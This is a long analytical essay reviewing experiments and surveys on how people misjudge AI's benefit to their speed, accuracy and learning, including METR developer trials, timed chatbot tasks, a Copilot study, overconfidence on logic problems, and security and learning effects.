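The average is 19%, which TFD reports as about 20%, presumably because of rounding. Only the top left cell comes from the trial's overall result, and the other three quarters of the average rest on assumptions. Some of these favor AI. The table treats half of all tasks as missing, whereas METR found that 30% to 50% of developers held back *some* tasks. On the other hand, a job that shrinks from 20 hours to 2 is a far larger speedup than any in the table, so the 20% isn't an upper limit. TFD offers it as a rough exercise rather than a best guess, and notes that no calculation can truly correct for tasks that nobody observed.

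### A strong belief with nothing to check it against

In early 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year before. It based this on conversations with participants, although its own first trial is the best-known reason to distrust what developers say about their speed. METR's belief is not a measurement, but it seems reasonable to me because the raw estimates and the probable direction of the selection effects both support it.

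Nobody can calculate a perception gap without measuring the actual benefit. Suppose developers in early 2026 believed that AI cut their time by 40%. If the true figure was also 40%, their estimates had become accurate, but if it was 10%, they were 30 percentage points too optimistic, not much better than the programmers in the first trial. METR's data are compatible with either figure after allowing for the missing tasks.

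One might still be able to compare the developers' forecasts with the results on the tasks they submitted, leaving out the ones they withheld. TFD's figures hint at the result. On tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour, they saved 12%. An hour is 12% of 500 minutes, so the developers expected more than they got unless those tasks would have averaged more than eight hours without AI. But unfinished tasks and doubtful time records distort this comparison too, and TFD gives no confidence intervals, so I wouldn't put much weight on it.

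Developers gave up paid work to avoid coding without AI, which is more convincing than a survey answer. Their refusals show that they valued the tools a good deal, but not that the tools saved them time. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber, which is a complaint about effort as much as about speed. People may also refuse because they enjoy working with AI or are out of practice without it. Most programmers in the first trial went on using Cursor even though AI had slowed the group down. The refusals make a real benefit somewhat more likely, since a tool that wasted everyone's time would presumably lose some of its users eventually, but we can't infer the size of the benefit from them.

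### Other ways to run the comparison

METR listed six ways forward. One was to run shorter, more intense experiments, and perhaps pay more, so that people would agree to work without AI. This would address the refusals directly, but each hour of data would cost more, and a short experiment would have little room for the long jobs on which agents may save the most time.

Another option is to assign AI by person, so that each developer uses it for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks. But those who dislike doing half of their work by hand would dislike doing all of it that way even more, and METR expects more people to decline to take part. An effect would also be harder to detect, because differences in skill would no longer cancel out. If 57 people were split into two groups, a few unusually fast developers in one group could hide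 the effect of AI or make it look as if AI had one.

METR could instead observe developers' ordinary work. Some of the available data are aggregate statistics. In February, for example, METR cited a figure that Claude Code wrote about 4% of the commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Transcripts of people's sessions with agents are far more detailed. They don't exclude developers who refuse to work without AI, but they contain no work done without AI for comparison, so someone still has to estimate the counterfactual time, or how long each job would have taken without it. METR tried this with 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff, and published the results in *Notes*, its series of informal research reports. It presents the method as a way to find an upper bound on the gain. The result would overstate the gain itself if, as seems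 likely, people give agents jobs that they would never have bothered to do without AI.

Questionnaires have the same difficulty, even more directly. METR still hopes that careful wording, combined with time-use studies, could produce useful results, so its 2026 survey asked about speed and value separately.

Evaluations that test what agents can do alone don't rely on people to judge how much time they saved. But an agent's success on a test task doesn't show how much faster a person works with it, because the person still has to choose the work, explain it and check it. The tests also become less informative as models improve. METR's *Progress Report* says that even its expanded set of tasks was nearly too easy for the newest models by early 2026.

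The remaining option is fixed tasks, where the researchers choose the work and give everyone the same assignment, so participants can't withhold the tasks that suit AI. This is less realistic because participants no longer work on their own projects, and familiarity with the code seemed to matter a great deal in the first trial. It also doesn't make participants any happier to work without AI. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 students build the same small web game. The comparison group got a restricted chatbot instead of no AI, partly because participants in no-AI studies often use ChatGPT anyway. The study therefore compares an agent with a weaker kind of AI help.

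METR made a similar compromise in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which is a speed factor of 1.8, or 45% less time. This result compares two models on one task, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, because every participant had one.

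Comparing each new model with its predecessor is attractive because participants never have to give up AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that testing a new model on about 50 one-hour tasks would cost roughly $10,000. The essay also identifies two problems. AI companies train their models on the clear, checkable tasks that suit experiments, so the measured gain will probably be larger than the gain in ordinary work. People's work also changes once a model makes part of it easy. For example, engineers used to build simple website components by hand, but few still do, so a later comparison on that task would measure progress on work that is now rare.

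By far the largest attempt to keep a group without AI took place in India in August 2026. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, randomized 6,806 employees of an IT services firm and expected about 5,000 to turn up. Each person had one day to work on 14 programming tasks with no AI, a weaker model, or a choice of weaker and stronger models. The firm removed everyone's existing AI tools without warning, and employees learned which group they were in only when they logged in, so nobody could skip the day because they had been assigned to work without AI. A task without a submission scores zero, so unfinished work still counts in the average.

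The design has its own selection effects, though. The researchers removed any task that the strongest model solved at the first attempt, which leaves out some of the work on which AI would save the most. They also never assigned employees without coding skills to work without AI, because they thought it would be unfair, and instead set their unaided score to zero. That assumption could make AI look very good for those employees. The comparison is real for the 4,250 experts and developers, with 849 of them working without AI. The trial's registration, dated August 10, gives no results. Its nine main hypotheses are all about how well people perform, so even clear results would show only the measured benefit, unless the researchers also asked the employees how much they thought AI had helped.

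## Timed laboratory experiments and why people misjudge

Few people mind working without AI when the tasks are short, as they usually are in laboratory experiments. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) timed American adults with and without a chatbot on extremely short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding the misspelt word in a sentence, and compared the times with what people expected.

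The researchers ran three preregistered experiments. They drew the tasks from a set of 24, with twelve easy tasks and a harder version of each. In the harder versions, for example, participants add seven numbers or name five Olympic medallists instead of one. Each task takes less than five minutes by hand. The chatbot, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, appeared in a window below the answer box.

### Fifty-six seconds expected, eight saved

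The researchers recruited two samples for the central experiment. The 600 people in the first sample read tasks without doing them and forecast how many seconds each task would take them alone and with help. Some of these people, chosen at random, imagined help from AI, and the rest imagined help from another participant who was highly intelligent.

The second sample, of 1,001 people, did four tasks each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, with copying and pasting disabled, or with the chatbot, which they had to prompt at least once per task. A hidden timer recorded how long they took. After each task they rated their effort on a seven-point version of the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. The researchers excluded wrong and careless answers, which made up less than 5% of answers in either condition, so that rushed work would not be counted as fast work.

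| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds (56%) |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds (8%) |

The measured saving could be due to chance (p = 0.07). On the easy tasks, AI added 10 seconds, although judging by the published errors, people expected it to save about 38. AI clearly sped up six of the 24 tasks and slowed down five. It saved about 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review but added about 35 seconds to naming the colour made by mixing black and white.

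The forecasters weren't simply optimistic about any kind of help, since they expected the intelligent human helper to save them only 11 seconds.

This gap is between one sample's average forecast and another's average time, so it doesn't show how wrong any individual was. The samples shared 307 people, but the researchers didn't compare each person's forecast with that person's time. The gap also concerns only forecasts, since the researchers didn't ask people who had just used the chatbot how many seconds it had saved.

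In another of the three experiments, 498 people could choose whether to use the chatbot, and they used it on 38% of the easy tasks. This weakens the objection that the experiment that required AI use made people use it where no sensible person would bother. Only 20% of the forecasters' answers about those easy tasks had favoured AI. Among those asked for another word for "enjoy", 54% used the chatbot.

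Yu and colleagues found no clear time saving among these volunteers either, but that comparison is weak because people may have chosen AI for the tasks they found hard. The effort ratings suggest they did, since those who chose AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, whereas people randomly assigned to use AI reported clearly less.

The last experiment, with 592 people, tested whether experience corrects the error. Participants first did one of three things: two tasks with AI, two tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire. Then everyone got two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They also agreed less strongly that working alone was faster, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

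The researchers warn of a feedback loop in which using AI strengthens the illusion, which leads to more use. The evidence that use strengthens the illusion is thin, because a difference of a third of a point on an agreement scale can't be converted into seconds. The increase in use is clear, but the researchers measured it minutes later, and some of it may be inertia, as when one participant wrote, "I used AI because it was there."

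### The programmers who guessed too low

An older experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), suggests the opposite. In 2022, the researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a small web server in JavaScript. They gave GitHub Copilot, which suggested lines and whole functions as the programmers typed, to 45 of them chosen at random. Most of the researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot.

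The experiment timed programmers from when they opened the assignment until their code passed all twelve tests. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. One group used Copilot and the other didn't, and thirty-five people in each finished and answered the closing survey. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a 56% reduction. The Copilot users estimated their gain at only 35%.

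The two percentages aren't in the same units. The paper describes the survey question once as how much faster the programmers had been and once as a percentage gain in productivity. If the programmers were estimating speed, 35% faster means 26% less time. The measured gain in speed was about 126% (161 ÷ 71 ≈ 2.26), so the underestimate would be larger than it looks.

The measurement is also imprecise. The confidence interval around the 56% saving runs from 21% to 89%, which includes both 26% and 35%. The programmers probably guessed too low, but the data don't rule out that they were right.

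| | Peng and colleagues | Becker and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | One small program, written from scratch | Changes to large, familiar projects | Simple questions and short texts |
| People | Freelance programmers | Experienced contributors | American adults |
| Tool | Copilot in 2022 | Mostly Cursor in early 2025 | GPT-4o chatbot |
| Estimate | Percentage gain, after the work | Speed factor, after the work | Seconds, before any work |
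| Believed change in time | −26% or −35% | −20% | −56% |
| Measured change in time | −56% | +19% | −8% |

Almost everything differs between these studies, so nobody can say which difference made the freelancers cautious and the others optimistic. The wording of the question can't fully explain the gaps, which are 21 percentage points or more, because reading "35%" as a gain in speed rather than a cut in time changes the freelancers' estimate by only 9 points.

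Lobentanzer attributes the contrast between the two programming studies to the task, because a self-contained exercise needs none of the background knowledge that a large project does. Experience may also matter, since the less experienced programmers in the Copilot experiment seemed to gain more, although that result is borderline (p = 0.06). Both points help explain why the measured effects differ so much, but not why programmers' beliefs about the benefit were fairly close in the two studies. If programmers estimate a moderate time saving whatever the actual effect, they will guess too low when AI helps a lot and too high when it slows them down.

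The simple tasks fit that pattern less well, because people were also too optimistic about the harder versions, where AI could help more. A better test would be to give the same people several tasks on which AI's true effect ranges from harmful to very helpful, and ask them the same question after each.

### The job nobody did by hand

Nate Rush, a METR researcher, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the 2025 trial doesn't fully address why the perception gap exists. The most basic of several proposed explanations is that people never see how long the job would have taken without AI.

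This alone predicts that estimates will be inaccurate, but not that they will be too favourable to AI. For that, people would also have to imagine manual work as slower than it is, and there is some evidence that they remember it that way. Hart, Warren and Edwards (2025), in *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days*, logged the keystrokes of 33 students on programming assignments and later asked them how many hours they had worked. The study did not involve AI. The median estimate was 1.45 hours for every hour worked, although most of the students had said they could remember how long they had worked.

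An error of that size could create a large perception gap. A programmer who remembers 50-minute repairs as taking 72 minutes will think AI saved her time even if the same repairs take 60 minutes with AI. But if she overestimates her time with AI just as much, the two errors cancel out. The bias appears only when one time is recorded and the other is remembered, as in the METR trial, where the programmers wrote down how long they worked. The students were also beginners, and they may have counted short breaks that the keystroke model left out.

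The forecasts are evidence against a general tendency to overestimate how long manual work takes. People who forecast times for simple tasks were only about 5 seconds off for work without AI, but their forecasts for work with AI were half the actual time. METR's programmers made the same kind of error, with good forecasts for unaided work and far too short ones for work with AI. After the work, they knew how long it had taken with AI, so an overestimate of the saving had to come from overestimating the manual time. Not seeing the manual time makes that error possible, but it can't explain the error in the forecasts.

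It also makes the error hard to unlearn. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalysed METR's public data and found that AI may have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the 246 tasks. If researchers with a randomized trial can't narrow that range, a programmer can hardly learn from experience which tasks went faster. None of these experiments showed people their own unaided times on similar tasks before asking for their estimates, which would test how much this matters.

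### Less effort mistaken for less time

People may also conclude that AI saved them time because it made the work feel easier. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) suggest this possible cause in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, a companion study with 1,237 participants and a slightly different list of tasks. AI lowered reported effort by 0.61 points on the seven-point scale but made no clear difference to the average time, though forecasters had expected it to save 68.5 seconds. People who said they disliked thinking hard expected larger time savings.

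If this explanation is right, people whose effort fell most should overestimate their time savings the most, and the error should disappear when AI doesn't make the work easier. The companion study can't test either prediction, because participants didn't report after a task how much time they thought they had saved.

Two findings count against the simplest version of this explanation. In the larger study, people expected unaided work to take more effort than it did (2.66 points against 2.36), but they forecast its duration almost correctly, so overestimating the effort didn't lead them to overestimate the time. And METR's programmers logged their hours accurately when using AI, so they evidently noticed the time passing. If ease misled them, it would have to have made them overestimate how long the job would have taken without AI.

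Research on the sense of time doesn't settle the matter. Hart and colleagues cite work in which mentally demanding tasks seemed longer in hindsight to people who hadn't known they would have to judge the length. That would make easy, AI-assisted work seem short. But *Cognitive effects on experienced duration and speed of time* describes a well-known meta-analysis in which the effect reversed when people knew in advance, as people recording their hours do. The paper's own experiment, on sequences of about a minute, reproduced neither pattern.

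People may not judge their own effort accurately. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students read short Java programs, sometimes with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. A small motor on the arm or shoulder buzzed every few seconds, and the students pressed a button on their finger as soon as they felt it. People respond more slowly when their minds are busier. The students' reaction times were 11.2% longer when they had AI, even after the researchers excluded moments when the students were typing, but the students rated the workload about the same with or without it.

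Moving between the code and a chat window may tire people without their noticing. That could help explain why they leave some of AI's drawbacks out of their estimates, although nobody in this experiment estimated time. This explanation also doesn't fit well with the results on the simple tasks, where AI users reported less effort.

People may misjudge AI's benefit because they confuse ease with speed. In the annotation experiments of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people who labelled quotations with suggestions from a language model were no faster than people without them, but most of the assisted groups rated their experience of the task more highly. This shows that AI can improve how work feels without making it faster, as the explanation requires, but the explanation itself is still a conjecture.

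### Prompting, waiting and checking

When people picture AI doing a task, they may think of the few seconds in which the answer appears and forget their own part. Lijo writes this part as P + L + V, where P is the time spent telling the AI what to do, L the wait and V the time spent checking. However good the AI is, the work can't take less time than that, so if the job takes H minutes by hand,

speed factor ≤ H ÷ (P + L + V)

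On the simple tasks, prompting took 48.7 seconds on average, and reading and using the answer took another 37.6. Forecasters had expected the whole task to take 43.3 seconds with AI, which is less than the prompting alone. The task took 93.7 seconds without AI, so even if reading and using the answer had taken no time, AI could have made it at most 1.9 times as fast. People expected it to be about 2.3 times as fast.

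The "prompting" figure probably includes time spent reading the question, which people working alone also had to do. Waiting hardly mattered, since it took only about 3 seconds in the companion study. Typing mattered more, as people who pasted the question into the chatbot finished in about 66 seconds, compared with 102 for the others.

In the companion study, people expected AI to save them more than two minutes on a logic puzzle. They instead took nearly two minutes longer with it, mostly because they had to read GPT-4o's long, technical answers. One participant told GPT-4o that it was "getting a bit abstruse" and asked for simpler terms.

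This is the best-supported explanation of the forecasts, because the error is in the estimates of how long tasks take with AI, and the uncounted steps take long enough to account for it. The evidence is indirect, since nobody asked the forecasters what they had included. An experimenter could have half the forecasters estimate the time for prompting, waiting and checking separately before giving a total. If people simply forget these steps, that half should be much less optimistic than the other.

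Overlooking the time spent on prompting and checking is a weaker explanation for estimates people make after finishing a task. METR's programmers had included that time in their recorded hours and still believed that AI had saved time. They could have overlooked only the work they did after they stopped recording their time.

Lijo illustrates this with an invented example. Two analysts use AI to draft a brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes, leaving the errors for someone else to find. The second analyst will feel that AI saved 84 minutes, and timing the task would show the same saving. Perceived and measured benefit agree, but neither accounts for the consequences of the errors.

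### Expectations that survive the work

If people repeat what they expected, their estimates after the work should resemble their forecasts, whatever effect AI had. In the METR trial, estimates fell only from 24% before the work to 20% after it. In the Copilot experiment, Peng and colleagues showed the group without Copilot a one-minute demonstration video and asked how much Copilot would have helped them. Their average answer was 35%, the same as the average among people who had just used it.

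The match could be a coincidence, since two groups can reach the same average for different reasons. Using Copilot did raise the highest monthly price at which people would still want to hear about its release. The average survey answer was about $27 among those who had used it and $17 among the rest.

Doctors' impressions of whether AI saves them time also seem to depend little on how much time they actually save. Lobentanzer reports on a study of 252 physicians with AI tools that draft their notes. 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but according to the records, they were no more likely to have saved time than the physicians who didn't think so. Heavier use did go with modest savings, so many of the physicians who thought they were saving time may still have been right.

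Researchers can test expectations by giving people a fake AI. von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In one round the researchers described the mouse accurately, and in two others they claimed AI was steering it, once with the help of a sensor under the student's other hand. The students' expectations rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale, but their speed and accuracy didn't change. Their later ratings of workload, performance and usability didn't clearly improve either.

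This is evidence, though not decisive, that expectations don't automatically carry over into later judgments. In interviews, several students still called the fake AI "faster" or "smoother", and von Felten and colleagues cite an earlier sham experiment in which people's ratings of their own performance did stay higher afterwards. Unlike programmers, the students had also done the same clicking with and without the supposed AI in a single session, so they could compare the two. Expectations may have more influence without such a comparison, but no experiment has yet combined a real AI tool, randomly raised expectations and a later estimate of the time saved.

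### Remembering the best cases

A programmer who once got a day's work out of AI in ten minutes will probably remember that better than the dozen times she spent five minutes on a useless answer. If such successes dominate people's memories, an overall estimate of AI's benefit made weeks later should be more optimistic than the average of estimates made right after each task, and the difference should grow with time.

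None of these experiments tests this explanation. The Copilot programmers, who guessed low, did only one task and answered soon afterwards, so they had no collection of memories to choose from. Their low guesses are consistent with the explanation, but other differences between the studies could also account for them. The companion study provides weak evidence against it, since people who used AI often didn't forecast larger savings than people who rarely did. However, frequent users have presumably had more failures as well as more successes.

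The delay before METR's exit interviews varied between programmers, so in principle one could check whether optimism grows with time, but sixteen people are too few to tell. A future trial could ask for an estimate after every task and compare the average with the estimate people give at the end.

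## Experiments on correctness and learning

People can use a clock to judge whether AI saved them time, but they have no similar check on whether it made their answers more accurate, because a wrong answer they believe looks the same to them as a right one. Learning is even harder to judge because it shows only later, when they have to work without help. Researchers have tested both kinds of judgement by asking people how well they did and comparing these self-assessments with their scores.

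### Four points too many, with AI and without it

For *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues gave American adults 20 multiple-choice logic problems modelled on the Law School Admission Test. In the second of two experiments, 245 people worked with a ChatGPT window next to each problem and had to prompt it at least once before answering. Another 207 worked without AI. At the end, everyone estimated how many problems they had solved correctly. The researchers promised a 50 pence bonus for an accurate estimate so that people would take the question seriously.

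| Average score out of 20 | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed | 17.13 | 13.62 | 3.51 |
| Actual | 13.31 | 9.71 | 3.60 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 | −0.09 |

AI raised scores by 3.6 points. People overestimated their own scores by about the same amount with AI (3.8 points) as without it (3.9 points). Without the comparison group, the overestimate among AI users could have been mistaken for an effect of AI. The two groups' estimates of their own scores differed by 3.5 points, almost exactly the real gain.

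People are often too confident about their own performance, with or without AI, so an experiment that tests only AI users can't separate this ordinary overconfidence from an effect of AI. The first experiment by Fernandes and colleagues had no unaided group, so they compared its 246 AI users with 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. They estimated that the AI users' bias was about twice that of the unaided group (0.45 against 0.23 on their statistical model's scale). In the second experiment, the estimates were 0.63 with AI and 0.75 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

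Fernandes and colleagues attribute the change to the smaller sample, which makes the estimates less precise. But the second experiment is the fairer comparison, because the researchers recruited both groups the same way and offered them the same bonus.

This study is also flawed, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. Someone who rushed through the problems alone was likely to be excluded, while someone who pasted every problem into ChatGPT without thinking may have taken long enough to stay in. The exclusions therefore probably make the unaided group look more careful than it was and understate how much AI raised scores. Their effect on the comparison of overconfidence is hard to guess.

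### Errors that people don't suspect

An equal overestimate in points can matter more when people have AI, because they make fewer errors and the overestimate is a larger share of them. The AI users got 6.7 problems wrong on average and believed they had got 2.9 wrong, or 43% of the true number. People without AI got 10.3 wrong and believed they had got 6.4 wrong, or 62%.

People also could not tell very well which of their answers were wrong. After each problem, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. AI users averaged 86 on correct answers and 83 on incorrect ones, while people without AI averaged 78 and 73. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right answer had the higher confidence rating about 62% of the time with AI and 61% without it, compared with 50% for guessing.

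The two groups may have been overconfident for different reasons. In the first experiment, 59% of participants relied heavily on ChatGPT, and many of them copied the problem into the chat and took its answer. For them, estimating their own score largely meant estimating ChatGPT's. Participants thought ChatGPT alone would solve 17.7 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.65 when the researchers ran it 100 times. The published spread suggests that a few people entered numbers above 20, but subgroups with no sign of such answers gave similar averages. People working alone had no chatbot to overrate, so the two groups' near-identical overestimates may be partly a coincidence.

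### A real gain and an exaggerated one

An overestimated score is different from an overestimated benefit. The perception gap concerns the benefit, so it compares two differences:

perception gap = (believed score with AI − believed score without AI) − (actual score with AI − actual score without AI)

The gap between perceived and measured benefit equals a person's overestimate of her score with AI minus her overestimate of her score without it. Someone who overestimates her score by four points both with and without AI therefore judges AI's benefit correctly.

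The first experiment can serve as a numerical example because the AI users also estimated how many problems they would have solved without AI. The actual score without AI comes from Jansen and colleagues' participants.

| Average score out of 20 | With AI | Without AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed | 16.50 | 11.61 | 4.89 |
| Actual | 12.98 | 9.45 | 3.53 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 2.16 | 1.36 |

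AI raised its users' scores by about 3.5 points, but they believed it had raised them by 4.9. They overestimated the gain by 1.4 points, so roughly 72% of the benefit they perceived was real. They also overestimated their scores by 3.5 points, and a manager who heard only that figure might wrongly conclude that AI had not helped.

The believed gain here is larger than the 3.5 points in the second experiment, mainly because of the unaided scores. AI users thought they would have solved 11.6 problems alone, while people who actually worked alone believed they had solved 13.6. The AI users had predicted almost the same unaided score (11.64) before they started, so using ChatGPT didn't cause their lower estimate. The different samples and the bonus might explain some of the difference. Still, this result resembles the timing experiments, in which people also had to imagine the condition they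 hadn't experienced.

Using the chatbot didn't correct the overestimate either. Before the test, participants expected AI to add 4.3 points, and afterwards they thought it had added 4.9.

### Does knowing about AI help?

Fernandes and colleagues gave the AI users a questionnaire on AI literacy, which covers technical understanding, critical appraisal of AI and practical use. People who scored higher on technical understanding did no better on the test but overestimated their results slightly more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. Judging by the published figures for the first experiment, someone one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated by about 0.8 points more than the average participant.

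Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. But the questionnaire measures how much people say they know about AI, and those who rate their knowledge highly may also rate themselves highly at logic problems, with or without a chatbot. The experiment can't rule out this explanation because the researchers didn't give the questionnaire to the unaided group. A correlation of 0.2 also accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's errors. Technical knowledge didn't protect people from overconfidence, but the evidence that it makes them more overconfident is weak.

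People may benefit more from information about their own behaviour than from general knowledge about AI. In an experiment by Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), reported in *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 people practised arithmetic with fractions, most of them with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between exercises, some participants read feedback on how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skills. Their odds of requesting a complete answer were about half those of AI users who got no feedback, and they did better on a later test without AI. The feedback also prompted them to reflect on how well they understood the work, so more accurate self-assessment may have helped. But they could also have followed the feedback's advice without judging themselves any better.

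### More confidence in less secure code

An older experiment gives stronger evidence that AI itself can distort people's judgement, because the people without AI were less confident. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) had 47 people, mostly students, write short programs in which security mattered. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without AI. Both groups could search the web. Two raters marked each answer for security, and participants rated the security of their own answers.

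| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message cryptographically | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

The groups differed little on a fifth task, in C. But on all five tasks, the people with AI rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the people without it did. Among those whose encryption solutions were insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without it. The programmers without AI evidently had some idea that their solutions were poor.

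One participant's session suggests how the mistake can arise. The assistant's code for signing a message failed because a line was missing. The participant used the error messages to work out which library the code needed, wrote tests, and submitted the program once it passed them. The signature worked but was insecure. The error messages and tests showed whether the code ran, but nothing prompted the participant to check whether an attacker could break the signature.

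The evidence on security is weaker than the paper's summary implies. In the unaided group, 21% is three people, and in the AI group, 3% is one person. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the effect of AI narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, no individual task showed a significant effect after they corrected for running several tests. The safer conclusion is that AI made people more confident without making their code more secure.

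The size of the harm may also have changed with the tools. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which AI suggestions led to only about 10% more security bugs in C. It also cites a 2023 replication study in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from about 37% to 27%. Neither figure measures whether programmers had become better judges of their code.

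In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people whose answers were secure trusted the AI assistant less. On the file-access task, they rated their trust in it at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for people whose answers were insecure. Participants with some background in security also copied the assistant's output less often on most tasks. On the database task, they copied about 7% of its suggestions, compared with 25% for those without that background. Knowledge of the subject may therefore protect people better than knowledge of AI does. However, the researchers didn't assign people's security backgrounds, so other differences between the groups could explain the result.

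### Learning less without noticing

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial on learning, which tested whether AI helps pupils with mathematics in a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but withheld the solution, and the rest without AI.

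According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, pupils who used an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test without help. Pupils who used a version that gave hints solved 127% more practice problems, but did no better or worse on the test than those without AI.

Maier and colleagues note that the pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't recognise the decline. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where two of the researchers work, reports that even high-achieving pupils who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. Their practice results may have misled them, because a page of correct solutions looks like success, and only a test without the chatbot shows how much of it was the pupil's own.

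Programmers in a smaller experiment were apparently more aware of what they had missed. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

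The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the quiz. The paper reports this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. In a survey after the quiz, the people without AI also rated their own learning higher on a seven-point scale, which is consistent with their higher scores.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and a seven-point rating can't show whether the AI users knew how much less they had learned. Participants had also just taken the quiz, which may have shown them what they didn't know, although both groups found it about equally hard. Having half of the participants rate their learning before the quiz and half after it would show how much the quiz affected their judgment.

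### Students who judged the benefit correctly

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly assigned students to a group that could use any generative AI or a group that had to work without it. About a week later, everyone took a ten-question test without AI. The students then estimated how many questions they had answered correctly and how many they would have got right in the other group. These estimates were in the same units as the test scores, so the researchers could compare the two.

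| | AI's effect on the test score, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Measured effect | +5.1 |
| Belief of students who had access to AI | +3.8 |
| Belief of students who had no access | +25.2 |

Access to AI raised students' scores on a ten-question test by about half a correct answer. Students with access thought it had given them 0.4 more correct answers, while students without access thought it would have given them 2.5 more.

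The students who had access to AI judged its benefit well even though they misjudged their scores. Students with and without access both believed they had got about 37% of the questions right, but the true average was 51%. Those with access were about equally pessimistic about how they would have done without AI, so the error largely cancelled out when they estimated the difference. Those without access thought AI would have raised their scores from about 37% to about 63%, and so overestimated its benefit about fivefold. On the logic problems, by contrast, people overestimated their scores. Taking a test from memory a week later may make people underestimate how well they did, but neither experiment tested that.

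Contractor and Reyes conclude that students judge the size of the effect accurately only after using AI. That can't be a general rule, because the people solving logic problems became slightly more optimistic after using it, and METR's programmers were still wrong after weeks of work. The students with access may have judged better because they took the test unaided before estimating the effect, and could ask themselves which facts they remembered and where they had learned them. The programmers had no comparable way to see what AI had contributed to a finished task.

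The average belief can also be accurate even when individual students are wrong. Many students with access answered that AI had made no difference. Some were probably right, since about a third of those with access didn't use AI in the first session, but others may have missed a real gain while classmates imagined one. However, the subgroups that gained most from AI also tended to believe they had gained most.

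The students with access were less accurate about other people. On average, they estimated that AI had helped others by 10.6 points, about twice the measured effect.

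## Surveys, and the different questions they ask

Even people who judge AI's effect perfectly can report a larger benefit in a survey than researchers would find by timing them. In its trials, METR timed tasks that programmers had listed before they knew whether they could use AI. Surveys usually ask people about the work they do now, and AI may have changed which tasks they do. A researcher who makes ten charts a day because AI makes them easy can truthfully say that making them by hand would have taken her all week. But without AI, she would have made two and spent the rest of the day on something else.

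### One day's work, measured three ways

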